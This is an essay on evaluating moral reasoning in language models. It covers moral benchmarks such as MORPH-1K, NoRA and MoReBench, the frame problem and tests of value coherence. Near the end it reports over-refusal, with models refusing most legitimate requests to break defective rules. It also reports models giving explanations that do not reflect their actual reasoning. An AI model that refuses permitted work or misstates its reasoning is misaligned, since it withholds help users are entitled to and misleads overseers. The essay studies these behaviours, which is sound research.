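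These changes affect more than the wording, because whether the hostages are strangers or one's own family is a fact about the situation. Many people think that fact matters morally, but a strict utilitarian would disagree. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a clearer failure in tests using groups of nearly identical claims, some reasonable and some not. Inducing an emotion in the prompt led models to rate the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones in 3 to 20 per cent of the groups, and smaller models did this more often.

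Models can also make the opposite mistake and miss a change that matters. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that models' ratings of 30 moral scenarios closely matched people's, but not after a few words were changed. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than wrongfully convicted ones, but the models rated both about equally. People also objected to trapping stray cats but not to trapping rats. The four models were older or fairly small, so stronger ones may do better. Still, a model can match people on familiar scenarios by having learned how people usually rate scenarios of that general kind.

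A machine that judges text therefore has to respond to changes that matter and ignore the rest. A feature table easily ignores irrelevant changes, but it also misses any relevant fact that has no column. Language models can respond to any fact in the text, but they can also respond to its tone, its narrator and the order in which someone asks for the answer.

### Using a language model as a translator

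One way to combine these strengths is to use a language model to extract the morally relevant features from a story and an explicit, readable model to predict people's verdicts from those features, as Joseph Kwon, Joshua Tenenbaum and Sydney Levine did. In the key-and-cyclist case, the language model would fill in the ones and zeros in the earlier table.

Other systems have the language model write logical formulas. Logic-LM, which Liangming Pan and colleagues published in 2023, does this for general reasoning problems rather than moral ones. It passes the formulas to a solver, a program that derives what follows from them. If the solver rejects a formula, the language model receives the error message and tries again. A moral version could use the deontic logic described earlier, with duties that people have written and checked.

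A person who doubts the verdict can find the entry behind it and correct it, as with any derivation in logic. Whoever chose the weights or the duties can also defend them in public, which nobody can do for the billions of weights in a neural network. Using the word "abandoned" instead of "passed" changes the verdict only if it changes an entry.

But the choice of word may well change an entry. Suppose the language model reads that the woman "abandoned" the cyclist and concludes that nobody else was helping. It then scores stopping as 1 instead of 0 in the column for help that nobody else is giving. With the weights from the earlier survey example, the predicted share of people who would stop rises from 43 to 85 per cent. The explicit model has calculated correctly from a false description, and its tidy output may make the error look more trustworthy. A solver can reject a badly formed formula,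 but its error messages won't reveal that a well-formed one is false.

Small errors also add up. If a story requires ten entries and the language model gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all ten will be right only about 60 per cent of the time. In a close case, one wrong entry is enough to change the verdict, though not every wrong entry does.

The list of features is also still a limit. Kierans and colleagues note that Kwon's method finds features by having models compare variations of a scenario, which works in controlled settings but does not generalise to new situations. A language model could read about the insulin and suggest a new column for it. But the explicit model would have no weight for that column, so someone would have to collect more human judgements or choose a number. If the language model chose the number, it would again be making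 the judgement that the explicit model was supposed to make.

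## Who decides which facts matter?

Encoding a situation as logic, numbers, a feature table or prose starts with a description, and any situation has endlessly many true descriptions. The woman with the key passes parked cars and lit windows on her way to her friend's house. She made her promise on a particular day of the week, and the bicycle's wheels have a particular number of spokes. Nobody writes all of this down. The writer may have judged a missing fact irrelevant or may never have noticed it, and a machine that receives only the encoding can't tell which.

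Long before language models existed, artificial intelligence researchers ran into difficulty with one apparent solution, which is to give the machine every fact and let it work out which ones matter.

### The frame problem

In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described what they called the frame problem, which they met while trying to represent actions in logic. A programmer can write a formula stating that a phone call brings help, but the formula doesn't imply that the call leaves the promise, the cyclist's leg and the colour of the bicycle unchanged. With 20 kinds of event and 100 facts, the programmer might need almost 2,000 extra statements about what does not change. The event calculus avoids this with its general rule about lasting states, and most researchers now regard this narrow version of the problem as largely solved.

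A wider version of the problem is deciding what is relevant. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with a story about three robots. The first has to fetch its spare battery from a room that contains a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are both on a wagon. The robot knows this, but it pulls the wagon out without working out that the bomb will come too. The designers make the second robot work out the consequences of its actions, and the bomb explodes while the robot is still deducing facts such as that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. They tell the third robot to ignore irrelevant consequences. It sits outside the room, finding thousands of them and marking each one to be ignored.

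*What Does the Frame Problem Tell us About Moral Normativity?* (Horgan and Timmons, 2009) applies the frame problem to ethics. Cognitive scientists often treat thinking as computation, in which the mind manipulates representations according to rules that a programmer could write down. This approach has long failed to solve the frame problem. Horgan and Timmons think the problem supports the view that exceptionless general principles cannot fully capture morality, and that people can master morality without them.

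The key-and-cyclist case shows why it is so hard to write a rule for moral relevance. Suppose the friend rang earlier to say that her son was late home on his green bicycle. The colour of the bicycle now matters more than almost anything else on the road, and a program that ignored colours to save time would miss it. No sensible list of morally relevant features would have included the colour, which matters here because of a phone call that took place elsewhere.

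The implications for machines are less clear. The frame problem defeats a program that has to check facts one by one against a rule for relevance, but a language model has no such rule. Attention relates the parts of a text to one another, so a capable model that read about both the phone call and the green bicycle would probably connect them. This weakens the argument against computers in general, though the model still can't connect a detail that the person describing the case left out.

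### Dividing the world into things

Giving the machine everything would also require a complete list of facts, and the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith argued that there isn't one. In *On the Origin of Objects* (1996), he used "registration" to mean taking the world to consist of particular objects with particular properties. On his view, where one thing ends and another begins, and what kind of thing each one is, depend partly on what the person describing them is trying to do.

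Suppose a man with one shoe off is sitting on the kerb beside a bicycle. Someone turning this scene into data might see him as an injured cyclist, a man having a rest, a drunk or an obstacle on the pavement. They have to settle on one of these before they can write Injured(cyclist) or fill in a row of a feature table. That choice is already partly moral, since people stop for injured cyclists and tend to walk round drunks.

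Programmers chose the objects and properties that early AI programs worked with. Neural networks depend on programmers less for this, because they start from pixels or words and form their own distinctions during training. Smith considered this a real advance, but not enough. People who judge well check their descriptions against the world and revise them when they don't fit. If the man on the kerb says he is diabetic and feels faint, the woman drops the word "drunk", because she cares whether she is right about him. In his talk *Reckoning and Judgment*, Smith used "reckoning" for the calculation that computers excel at, including recent machine learning. According to the University of Toronto, where he taught, he used "judgment" to mean "dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action".

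This is a good argument that choosing a description takes judgement, at least when something important depends on it. It is weaker as an argument that machines can't choose well, because it then also needs Smith's claim that systems of this kind cannot be committed to getting the world right. A machine that changed "drunk" to "diabetic" after hearing the man speak would at least behave as if it had that commitment. Researchers can test such behaviour without settling what commitment is, and some have started by testing whether machines notice the relevant facts, which is a more basic ability.

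### Five ways to give away the answer

Most of these tests use vignettes, which are short written cases, and the way people write vignettes makes the noticing easy. In an appendix to *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov and colleagues describe five editorial moves that point out the moral features in advance. The key-and-cyclist case uses nearly all of them:

1. The writer keeps only details whose moral importance is obvious. The case includes a promise and an injury, but not what else the woman is carrying.
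2. The writer uses words that already contain a moral judgement, such as "steal", "lie" or "save". "Promised" and "injured" do the same job here.
3. The writer presents the situation as a dilemma, usually with a forced choice at the end. "Should she stop or go on?" hides the option of ringing the friend to say she will be late, which many people would think of first.
4. The writer removes things that might attract attention without mattering, such as weather, furnishings and brand names. The case does mention rain and a green bicycle, but very little else of this kind.
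5. The writer relies on the ordinary expectation that people mention things because they matter. A reader who learns that somebody has called an ambulance assumes that this bears on the answer.

The same events could also appear like this:

> It was twenty to six and raining. The woman had a bag of oranges, a letter from the bank and Dana's spare key. On Tuesday she had told Dana she would come by around six. Outside the chemist's, a green bicycle lay half off the pavement. A man sat next to it with one shoe off, holding his shin. A boy in a school blazer was on the phone, giving the name of the street. The number 14 bus pulled in.

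Now the reader has to decide whether "around six" was a promise and whether the man is hurt. The boy is probably calling an ambulance, but he could be telling his mother where to collect him. Even so, this version is heavily edited. It contains only about a dozen details, and an alert reader will guess that the man holding his shin matters more than the bus.

### What happens when the stories are less tidy?

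Kilov and colleagues tested how much such editing helps language models in two experiments. In the first, six models and a group of lay people read 12 vignettes from published datasets. For each case, they listed up to five morally relevant features, divided 100 points among them by importance, and gave a reason for each. They then recommended an action and identified what further information would help. Another 590 people compared the responses in pairs.

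The researchers used these comparisons to calculate a score β for each model, with the lay responses fixed at 0. The logistic choice formula then turns β into the probability that an assessor prefers the model's response to the lay one.

Four of the six models were better than the lay people at identifying relevant features. GPT-4o did best, with a β of 0.33, which means assessors would prefer its response about 58 per cent of the time.

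The second experiment used 12 new stories, with less loaded language and more irrelevant detail. In one, a volunteer called Ethan visits a family to see whether they could adopt a cat. The day is warm, a train goes by and dogs are barking. The family's three children are thin, wear threadbare clothes and try to hug him, but the story never uses the word "neglect". Ethan reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat, and his boss tells him not to tell anyone else what he saw. The question is what, if anything, he should do now.

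This time, 586 people assessed the responses, and three of the six models did worse than the lay people at identifying relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's winning rate fell the most, from about 53 per cent to 41 per cent. The other three models and a group of professional philosophers did about as well as the lay people. Two of the models also did worse at weighting the features, but none did significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching a clear conclusion. The weakness therefore seems to be at the start of the process, when the models identify what is relevant.

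The stories in the second experiment were new as well as less tidy, so we can't tell how much of the drop in the models' performance came from the noise and how much came from the first set being in their training data. The researchers also picked the best of several lay responses to each story, so the models that did worse than those responses don't necessarily notice less than an average person. The assessors were lay people too, and one who had noticed nothing wrong with Ethan's visit might have found a response about the children far-fetched.

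Twelve stories is also a small number, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones may do better.

### A thousand cases, with and without noise

Some of the same researchers tested newer models in July 2026 and reached a more hopeful conclusion. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) introduced MORPH-1K, which contains 1,000 cases from personal, professional and political life. They asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of each case, first on its own and then with a short emotional story, extra details or an unrelated earlier conversation added. If an addition is truly irrelevant, a good judge should list the same features both times, so the test doesn't require anyone to decide which features are correct.

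The two lists rarely match word for word, so the researchers used a model that turns a piece of text into a vector, such that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way. For each feature *a* in one list A, they found the closest feature *b* in the other list B, and then averaged:

S(A, B) = (1/|A|) · Σₐ maxᵦ cos(*a*, *b*)

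Here |A| is the number of features in A. The models' average scores were between 0.80 and 0.86, while lists from unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what they were about. A very small model, which the researchers included as a check, scored about as low on some kinds of noise as unrelated cases did, so the measure can detect at least large failures.

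A model's answers can be stable but wrong, however. Suppose a model responds to Ethan's story by listing the cat's welfare and the boss's instruction, but overlooks the children. If it gives the same list with and without the train and the barking dogs, it gets a high score. Kilov and colleagues accept that stability is necessary but not sufficient for moral sensitivity, and recommend occasional checks on the quality of the original lists.

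The average can also hide an important omission. Suppose a model lists ten features, and nine of them have a match of 0.9 in the second list. The tenth is the cyclist's injury, which the second list omits, and its nearest match scores 0.6. The average is then 0.87, only 0.03 lower than if the second list had included the injury and it had also matched at 0.9.

The cases were also favourable to the models. GPT-5.4 wrote them, and the researchers used a dictionary of moral vocabulary to reject any with too low a proportion of moral words, then favoured the clearest examples among the rest. This repeats the second editorial move across a thousand cases. Added details dilute the loaded words but do not remove them. MORPH-1K therefore provides good evidence that current models can keep track of features that the wording points out, but much less evidence that they can find features in neutral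 prose. The earlier experiments measured something different on older models, so the two sets of results are compatible.

### Can a bad smell change a verdict?

A model that names the same features might still weigh them differently. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested the choices that models make. They collected 30 short stories, ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant, which MORPH-1K later reused. A pleasant one might describe a picnic and an unpleasant one a foul smell. After the story came the word "Later" and a choice between two actions, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. The researchers measured the probability that the model gave to the action that followed a common moral rule, as a share of the total for both actions:

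*p*(follow) / (*p*(follow) + *p*(break))

In Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, unpleasant stories lowered this share by more than 30 per cent on average, even though the cases were clear-cut. Pleasant stories lowered it too. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered the share by a little over 10 per cent on average in the most affected model, so much of Llama's drop came from adding any story at all. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, shifted less, and several of its shifts were not statistically significant. Pictures, which the researchers tried on two small models, had much weaker effects than stories.

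Telling the models to ignore irrelevant circumstances did not reliably help. Letting them reason at length reduced the effect without removing it. In one example of this longer reasoning, a small model reasoned that an earlier bad experience with a roommate might have put the person in a bad mood. The task was to choose what to do, but the model seems to have been predicting what someone in that mood would do.

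People have similar weaknesses. In the psychological experiments that inspired the study, the smell of cinnamon rolls seemed to make people more helpful, and the noise of a lawnmower seemed to make them less helpful. A model that reacted to smells in the same way would match human verdicts more closely but reason worse.

Shaw and colleagues also had to decide whether the stories were irrelevant. They removed those about events such as a death in the family, because grief might excuse a person from ordinary duties. That is a sensible choice, but it is a moral judgement, and they acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the remaining stories are irrelevant for every purpose.

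### From stories to video

Video avoids some of these problems, since nobody has to put the scene into words. In *EgoNormia*, Rezaei, Fu and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,853 multiple-choice questions about clips filmed with wearable cameras. In one clip, a hiking companion is stuck in mud, and the wearer has to balance helping against staying safe. The model picks the best of five actions and the best justification. The strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. In a sample of 100 questions, most of the models' errors came from misjudging the norms, and less than a quarter from misperceiving the scene.

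The researchers also replaced the video with a detailed description written by another language model. GPT-4o's score fell from 40 per cent to 21 per cent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 45 to 31. Rezaei and colleagues conclude that language is fundamentally limited in capturing things like spatial relationships and visible emotions. A more modest conclusion is that these descriptions left out facts the questions depended on. A better observer might have included those facts, but would first have had to recognise that they mattered.

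Multiple-choice questions still do some of the work for the model by supplying the options. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *NoRA*, report that people often disagreed with EgoNormia's preferred answers. One of these concerned clearing up after mowing a lawn, although the mowing was still going on. Their own test uses 1,420 clips from the same source and requires a model to propose actions itself. The model must also connect each action to a reason, and each reason to something visible. The overall score is

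R = (Q_A · Q_F · Q_S)^(1/3)

where Q_A measures how well the model's actions match those in a reference answer, Q_F does the same for the visible facts, and Q_S for the connections between facts, reasons and actions. Multiplying them means that a model can't make up for missing the facts by guessing a plausible action.

GPT-5.2 scored highest of the 12 models, at 0.385. Most models were better at reporting visible facts than at finding the range of reasonable actions. In a badminton scene, for example, one model recognised the game and proposed serving the shuttlecock over the net, but missed that the person wearing the camera was holding it out to a nearby player.

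Li and colleagues asked three people for an immediate response to 30 of the clips, and the actions they chose matched the reference answers with an average score of only 0.257. This was not a fair comparison with the models, but it suggests that a sensible answer can score badly because the reference answer doesn't include it. The model's score of 0.385 therefore doesn't mean that it is 38.5 per cent competent. Even people who spent half an hour or more annotating each clip agreed more closely about the visible facts than about which action to choose.

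### Without an editor

To select the five-second clips, the annotators for *NoRA* began by finding moments of decision, so the models never had to work out that a decision was needed. The person wearing the camera had also already turned towards whatever was happening. The clips therefore don't test whether a machine would look towards the man on the kerb, or pick him out from several hours of recording. Most moments in an ordinary afternoon require no moral decision, and the clips also don't test whether a machine would leave people alone when nothing was wrong. A machine that treated everyone sitting down as an emergency would never miss an injured cyclist, but its constant interruptions would be unbearable.

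The clips don't let a machine find out more, either. The woman can ask the man whether he is all right, and his answer may change her whole description of the scene. Li and colleagues state that their test covers proposing and justifying a next action from recorded video, but not carrying it out or correcting it as events develop.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher who worked on *NoRA* and both studies led by Kilov, is more optimistic than these gaps might suggest. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, he writes that current models seem to have the moral perception that earlier systems lacked. He distinguishes analytical competence, which is recognising and understanding reasons, from practical competence, which is acting on them, and says his group has mostly studied the first. Noticing the man on the kerb without a prompt requires some of both, because nobody has posed a question to analyse.

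A test with unselected input would also be hard to mark. Kierans and colleagues point out that evaluations can cover only the features their designers anticipated. Somebody would have to watch the whole afternoon's recording and write down what mattered. A machine that noticed something that person missed would get no credit.

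## How close do current systems come to human moral reasoning?

For a written dilemma, experts can decide in advance what a good analysis should mention. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, recruited 53 people with training or experience in moral philosophy to set these criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. The researchers planned to publish half of the dilemmas and keep the rest private so that models would not be trained on them. In nearly three-fifths of the dilemmas, someone wants advice, for example on whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked. In the others, an AI system has to decide for itself, for example whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

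### Marking a moral analysis

Each dilemma has a rubric of at least 20 criteria, which a second expert reviewed. The criteria ask whether an answer identifies the relevant considerations, reasons clearly, explains how the considerations bear on one another, helps the person decide, and avoids harmful advice. Each has a weight from −3 to 3, and the negative weights are for things a good answer avoids. A short rubric for the key-and-cyclist case might look like this:

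| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recognises that the cyclist may need help | 3 |
| Considers that an ambulance is already coming | 2 |
| Treats the promise as a reason to go on | 2 |
| Suggests ringing the friend | 1 |
| Tells the woman to walk past without checking the injury | −3 |

An answer satisfies a criterion by doing something with a positive weight or avoiding something with a negative one. Ignoring the minus signs,

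score = (sum of the satisfied weights) / (sum of all the weights)

An answer scores (3 + 2 + 2 + 3)/11, or 91 per cent, if it covers everything here except the phone call. A blank answer scores 27 per cent, because it contains no bad advice. Negative weights are rarer in the real rubrics, where a blank answer would score about 10 per cent.

A language model, GPT-oss-120b, does the marking. Chiu and colleagues compared its decisions with those of human experts. In its worst category it scored 76, where 100 means perfect agreement, so individual marks are often wrong.

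Zhu and Lazar used the same judge to mark 13 models' answers to the 500 public dilemmas, and the models scored between 63 and 75 per cent. Chiu and colleagues looked mainly at reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before its answer. In these, 14 models satisfied 72 to 86 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harm, but only 27 to 65 per cent of those about how the considerations relate to one another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then among the best models at mathematics, had the lowest figure. Across the models, the scores had almost no correlation with results in mathematics, coding or general reasoning.

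Larger models often scored lower than smaller ones from the same developer. Chiu and colleagues suggest that response length, rather than weaker moral reasoning, explains this. Smaller models write out more of their steps, and a longer text has more chances to satisfy a criterion. After an adjustment for length, the largest model came first in four of the five families.

A smaller test, with 150 cases, is close to the norm problem because it asks models to reason within a given theory. The models averaged about 65 per cent for Kantian and utilitarian reasoning, and 57 to 58 per cent for virtue ethics and for a theory that bases morality on bargains between self-interested people.

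Human experts wrote about 500 words on each of 30 dilemmas. Two groups argued for opposite conclusions, and their best answers averaged 0.53 and 0.55, so the rubrics don't seem to favour one side. How the experts compare with the models is less clear, because the paper describes a scale from 0 to 100 but its formula, as printed, runs from −1 to 1. If the scale starts at 0, the experts scored well below the models. If it starts at −1, they satisfied about 77 per cent of the rubrics' weight, slightly more than the best model. Either way, experts trying to write a high-quality analysis missed at least a fifth of the available marks, so a score of 70 per cent is not in itself a sign of poor reasoning.

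### Giving models the philosophers' task

In June 2026, Zhu and Lazar argued that the test made models look worse than they are. Someone who answers a moral question chooses a line of argument and leaves other points out, whereas the philosophers had to list everything a good answer might contain. Zhu and Lazar therefore gave each model the philosophers' task of writing rubrics, using 100 of the dilemmas. The judge then checked whether each human criterion appeared in the model's rubric.

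| Model | Score for its own answers | Human criteria captured by its rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

They also found fault with the human rubrics. The instructions had asked for criteria that most good answers would meet, rather than ones tied to a single line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 public criteria against this rule and proposed replacements for those that failed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the replacements. This changed 44 per cent of the criteria, and the models' average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent.

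In one dilemma, someone hesitates to take medication a therapist recommended. A criterion written by a human required the answer to explain that refusing would leave the therapist "with an unclear path forward". The new version requires only that the answer address the practical implications of refusing, such as the effect on treatment. The complaint about the original criterion is reasonable, since a wise answer might never mention the therapist's difficulties.

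### Can the new measure tell strong reasoners from weak ones?

The results for the last four models in the table count against this reply. These models have between 3 and 8 billion weights, tiny by current standards. They scored about 10 to 18 points below the leading models when analysing a dilemma, but their rubrics captured about as many human criteria. Llama 3.1 8B's rubrics captured more of them than Gemini 2.5 Pro's did.

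Zhu and Lazar conclude that small models can also identify which considerations matter. They may be right, since a model can gain a lot of moral knowledge from ordinary text. But a high capture rate may also be easy to achieve, because the instructions were to list at least 20 criteria and longer lists have more chances of a match. In one sample, GPT-5.4 averaged 36 criteria per dilemma and the philosophers 23. The judge also had to accept any criterion that made "the same underlying evaluative point", even in a different form, so a vague criterion such as "considers the effects on everyone involved" might match several specific ones.

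One way to check the 86 per cent figure would be to compare the philosophers' rubric for one dilemma with a model's rubric for an unrelated one. If the judge still found 60 per cent of the human criteria, most of the 86 per cent would reflect what rubrics have in common rather than insight into the case. A stricter comparison by Zhu and Lazar, which used the cosine between text vectors, found a close counterpart for only 53.5 per cent of the human points. That method may understate the overlap, because it can miss the same point in different words. The true overlap is therefore uncertain.

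The rewritten benchmark doesn't separate models well either. Three leading models satisfied 58.5 per cent of the changed criteria before the rewrite and 96.3 per cent after it, while two small models went from 54.1 to 94.4 per cent. Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 per cent overall, slightly ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The new criteria may be fairer, but almost every model passes, so the benchmark can't show which of them reasons best.

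The figure of 44 per cent also depends on which model does the checking. Zhu and Lazar tried three models as checkers. GPT-5.4 was the strictest, and only 23.8 per cent of the human criteria failed with all three. All three checkers still rated the human criteria as less general than those of every model in the comparison. Some of this gap may reflect a bias towards the way language models write, but the philosophers probably did break their own rule fairly often.

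Models and philosophers wrote rubrics for 100 dilemmas, and the models' rubrics contained 2.26 times as many unique criteria, meaning points the other side did not make. Almost half of the models' unique criteria concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or suggesting next steps. The philosophers wrote shorter lists but contributed slightly more unique criteria about consequences, 917 against 878.

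In one dilemma, a music journalist must decide whether to write an admiring piece about a band whose singer faces credible allegations. Only the philosophers' rubric included the points that the other band members may be blameless and that another journalist would probably write the piece anyway. GPT-5.4 added that the investigation was unfinished and that the journalist might consult an editor. Both sets of points are sensible, but the philosophers' are more specific to this case.

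Writing a rubric mainly tests two of the four abilities Zhu and Lazar listed: identifying relevant facts and turning them into considerations. A person can write a good rubric and still write a one-sided essay. Zhu and Lazar accept that rubrics can't show whether a recommendation follows from the reasons given for it.

In his essay on frontier models, Lazar goes further and writes that reasoning well about a single written case is "either solved or solvable", and that current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. The rubric study supports part of the first claim but can't support the second, because it didn't test ordinary people. In the earlier experiments that did include lay people, several models did worse than those participants when the stories contained distracting detail.

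### The facsimile problem

Readers seem to find models' moral advice impressive. In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that a language model could rival an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. Joshua May told UAB Reporter that many people even prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to that of The Ethicist, an advice column in the *New York Times*. This is evidence about how the advice sounds to readers. Fluency and a considerate tone could raise ratings without improving the advice, and people can't easily tell when a confident answer has overlooked something.

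Such ratings can't rule out the facsimile problem, which May, Haas and their colleagues described in *Nature*. A language model's training data includes most of the well-known moral test questions and a great deal of commentary on them, so the model may handle a familiar dilemma well without being able to reason about a new one.

Haas and colleagues propose adversarial tests, with new questions designed so that a model can't succeed by guessing what the questioner wants to hear. Their example involves artificial insemination and a father who is also his child's half-brother. This could happen if a man who can't have children uses sperm from his own father. A model that relies on resemblance to familiar cases might condemn the arrangement as incest, though nobody has had sex with a relative. A competent judge might still object, but would need a different reason.

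They also want researchers to repeat each question with different wording and formats. According to UAB Reporter, the proposal cites a case in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended. Researchers should also vary both relevant and irrelevant facts, as in the earlier examples of the surprise party and the red bicycle. They have to replace such tests regularly, because a published question can end up in the next model's training data.

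Some evidence suggests that the reasons models give are not stable. *Language Model Moral Competence*, an unsigned review from Lazar's MINT Lab, describes a 2025 study by Keenan Samway and colleagues, who gave more than 50 models 640 versions of the trolley problem. The models appealed more to duties when they reasoned before answering, and more to consequences when they explained an answer afterwards. At least some of these explanations therefore don't describe the reasoning that produced the answer. People also make up reasons after the fact, so this doesn't clearly distinguish models from humans.

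May doesn't believe that current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might.

### Do a model's judgements fit together?

Someone with stable values should apply them consistently across cases. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported that language models have coherent preferences, and that larger models have more coherent ones. They asked models to choose between pairs of statements describing different outcomes, and found that a utility function fitted the choices well.

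Fitting a function to a fixed set of choices is a weak test because it may reveal little about new choices. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) therefore turned each of 100 statements into a "ladder" of seven versions, in which one desirable or undesirable feature grew stronger or weaker. They compared every version with 30 other statements, running each comparison 20 times and reversing the order in half of the trials.

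We could build such a ladder from the key-and-cyclist case. The bottom version would be "a passer-by helps a cyclist with a grazed knee", and the injury would get worse at each step. The comparison statement could be "a friend receives her key on time". If *p*₁ to *p*₇ are the proportions of trials in which the model chooses to help the cyclist, a coherent model should satisfy

*p*₁ ≤ *p*₂ ≤ … ≤ *p*₇

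A model fails if it ranks helping with a sprained wrist above delivering the key, but ranks delivering the key above helping with a broken leg.

GPT-5.4 passed in 41.3 per cent of comparisons when it answered without reasoning first and 58.6 per cent when it reasoned first. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, with 54.1 and 74.3 per cent. Lazar reports 70 to 80 per cent for the best models and 10 per cent for a model that had learned only to predict text. He also reports that models put the versions of a statement in the right order about 97 per cent of the time when they saw them side by side. So the models could usually tell which version was better, but didn't always apply that judgement when comparing a version with something else.

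A single changed answer out of 20 can make a whole ladder fail the test, so some failures may be trivial. Ajayi and colleagues added measures of the overall trend to distinguish small dips from larger failures. The test also passes flat curves, so a model that always chose the key, however bad the injury, would be scored as perfectly coherent. The researchers did not give human participants the same task, and people might not score 100 per cent either.

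According to MINT Lab, José Luiz Nunes and colleagues compared GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 with people on two questionnaires, one about abstract values and one about concrete cases. The models were about as consistent as people within each questionnaire, but their abstract values explained only 1 to 10 per cent of the variation in their concrete judgements, against 17 to 38 per cent for people. Both models are now old, and the human figures aren't high either.

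Vanessa Cheung and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models amplified human biases in moral decisions, including omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from doing nothing. Most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased. Such a model might answer "no" when asked whether the woman should stop for the cyclist, and also when asked whether she should walk on.

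MINT Lab describes a study of 52 models on the Moral Machine dilemmas. Larger models came closer to human preferences, but GPT-4 almost always chose the more popular option even when people favoured it only moderately. A model like this can agree with the majority and still fail the value problem, which requires predicting how opinion divides.

### From judging to acting

All these tests measure moral judgement, but a model can know what should be done and still not do it. Snoswell and colleagues write that current models are far better at moral understanding than at moral behaviour. They see this partly as an opportunity, because developers could use a model's judgement to train it to behave better.

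Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, studied one form of this gap. They had a language model write 1,290 requests for help with breaking a rule. In most of these the rule had lost its claim to obedience, because

- the body that imposed it had no authority to do so;
- the rule itself was unjust or pointless;
- somebody was applying it unfairly, for example to past conduct;
- the user had a good reason for an exception.

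One user is a journalist trying to get around censorship by an authoritarian government. Automated checks removed cases where a reasonable person could defend the rule or where the user's method, such as forgery, gave a separate reason to refuse.

Researchers collected responses from 18 model versions, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. The models refused 75.4 per cent of requests to break defective rules and helped with the other 24.6 per cent. They helped with 4.2 per cent of control requests, where the rule was sound, so they distinguished somewhat between defective and sound rules. But in 57.5 per cent of the cases with defective rules, the models engaged with the reason against the rule, and often still refused to help.

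The averages hide large differences between developers. Lazar reports that GPT models refused at almost the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved obedience, while Grok was willing to help in both cases. Claude and Gemini distinguished between the two better. He attributes the refusals to the training models receive after they have learned to predict text, rather than to an inability to understand the reasons.

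That explanation is plausible, but refusing isn't always a mistake. A chatbot can't check whether the user is a journalist, and it gives similar answers to many people, some of whom are lying. A developer might reasonably prefer a cautious policy, much as a clerk may follow a rule he thinks is bad. Pattison and colleagues made sure that a careful reader could tell from the request whether the rule was defective, but this assumes that the user is telling the truth. Their results are better evidence that a chatbot's actions can differ from its judgements than that every refusal was wrong.

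Lazar helped write this study, the one on coherence, and the optimistic reply to *MoReBench*. He also worked on the earlier experiment in which distracting detail made several models do worse. Sydney Levine worked on both *MoReBench* and the proposal in *Nature*, and Mazeika, who reported coherent preferences, also co-wrote *MoReBench*. The optimistic and pessimistic findings come mostly from different tests rather than from rival camps. Because a few people worked on many of these tests, the results are less independent than a reader might assume from the number of papers.

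A separate group, Arno Libert, Derck Prinzhorn and Daan Henselmans, tested actions more directly in their September 2026 paper, *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*. They placed nine models in three simulated jobs. In one, the model monitors an industrial site where a chemical leak is developing. An engineer asks it to enter an intervention code, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. Either choice is defensible, so the researchers didn't score which one a model chose. They reworded each scenario in five ways, raised the stakes in five steps and ran each combination 100 times. In further runs, they added information that settled the dilemma, such as the manager's permission.

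If *p* is the proportion of runs in which the model acts, the paper sets four conditions:

- Stability, *S*: rewording the scenario doesn't change *p*.
- Monotonicity, *M*: as the stakes rise, *p* moves in one direction or stays the same.
- Decisiveness, *D*: the model doesn't choose at random. *D* is 1 minus four times the average of *p*(1 − *p*), so it is 0 for a model that acts in exactly half of the runs.
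- Pareto viability, *P*: when everyone affected prefers one option and the authorities permit it, the model takes it. If it does so in a proportion *c* of the runs, *P* = 2*c* − 1.

The overall score is (*S* · *M* · *D* · *P*)^(1/4), with a negative *P* counted as 0. Because the four numbers are multiplied, a model whose decisions amount to coin tosses scores 0, however well it does otherwise.

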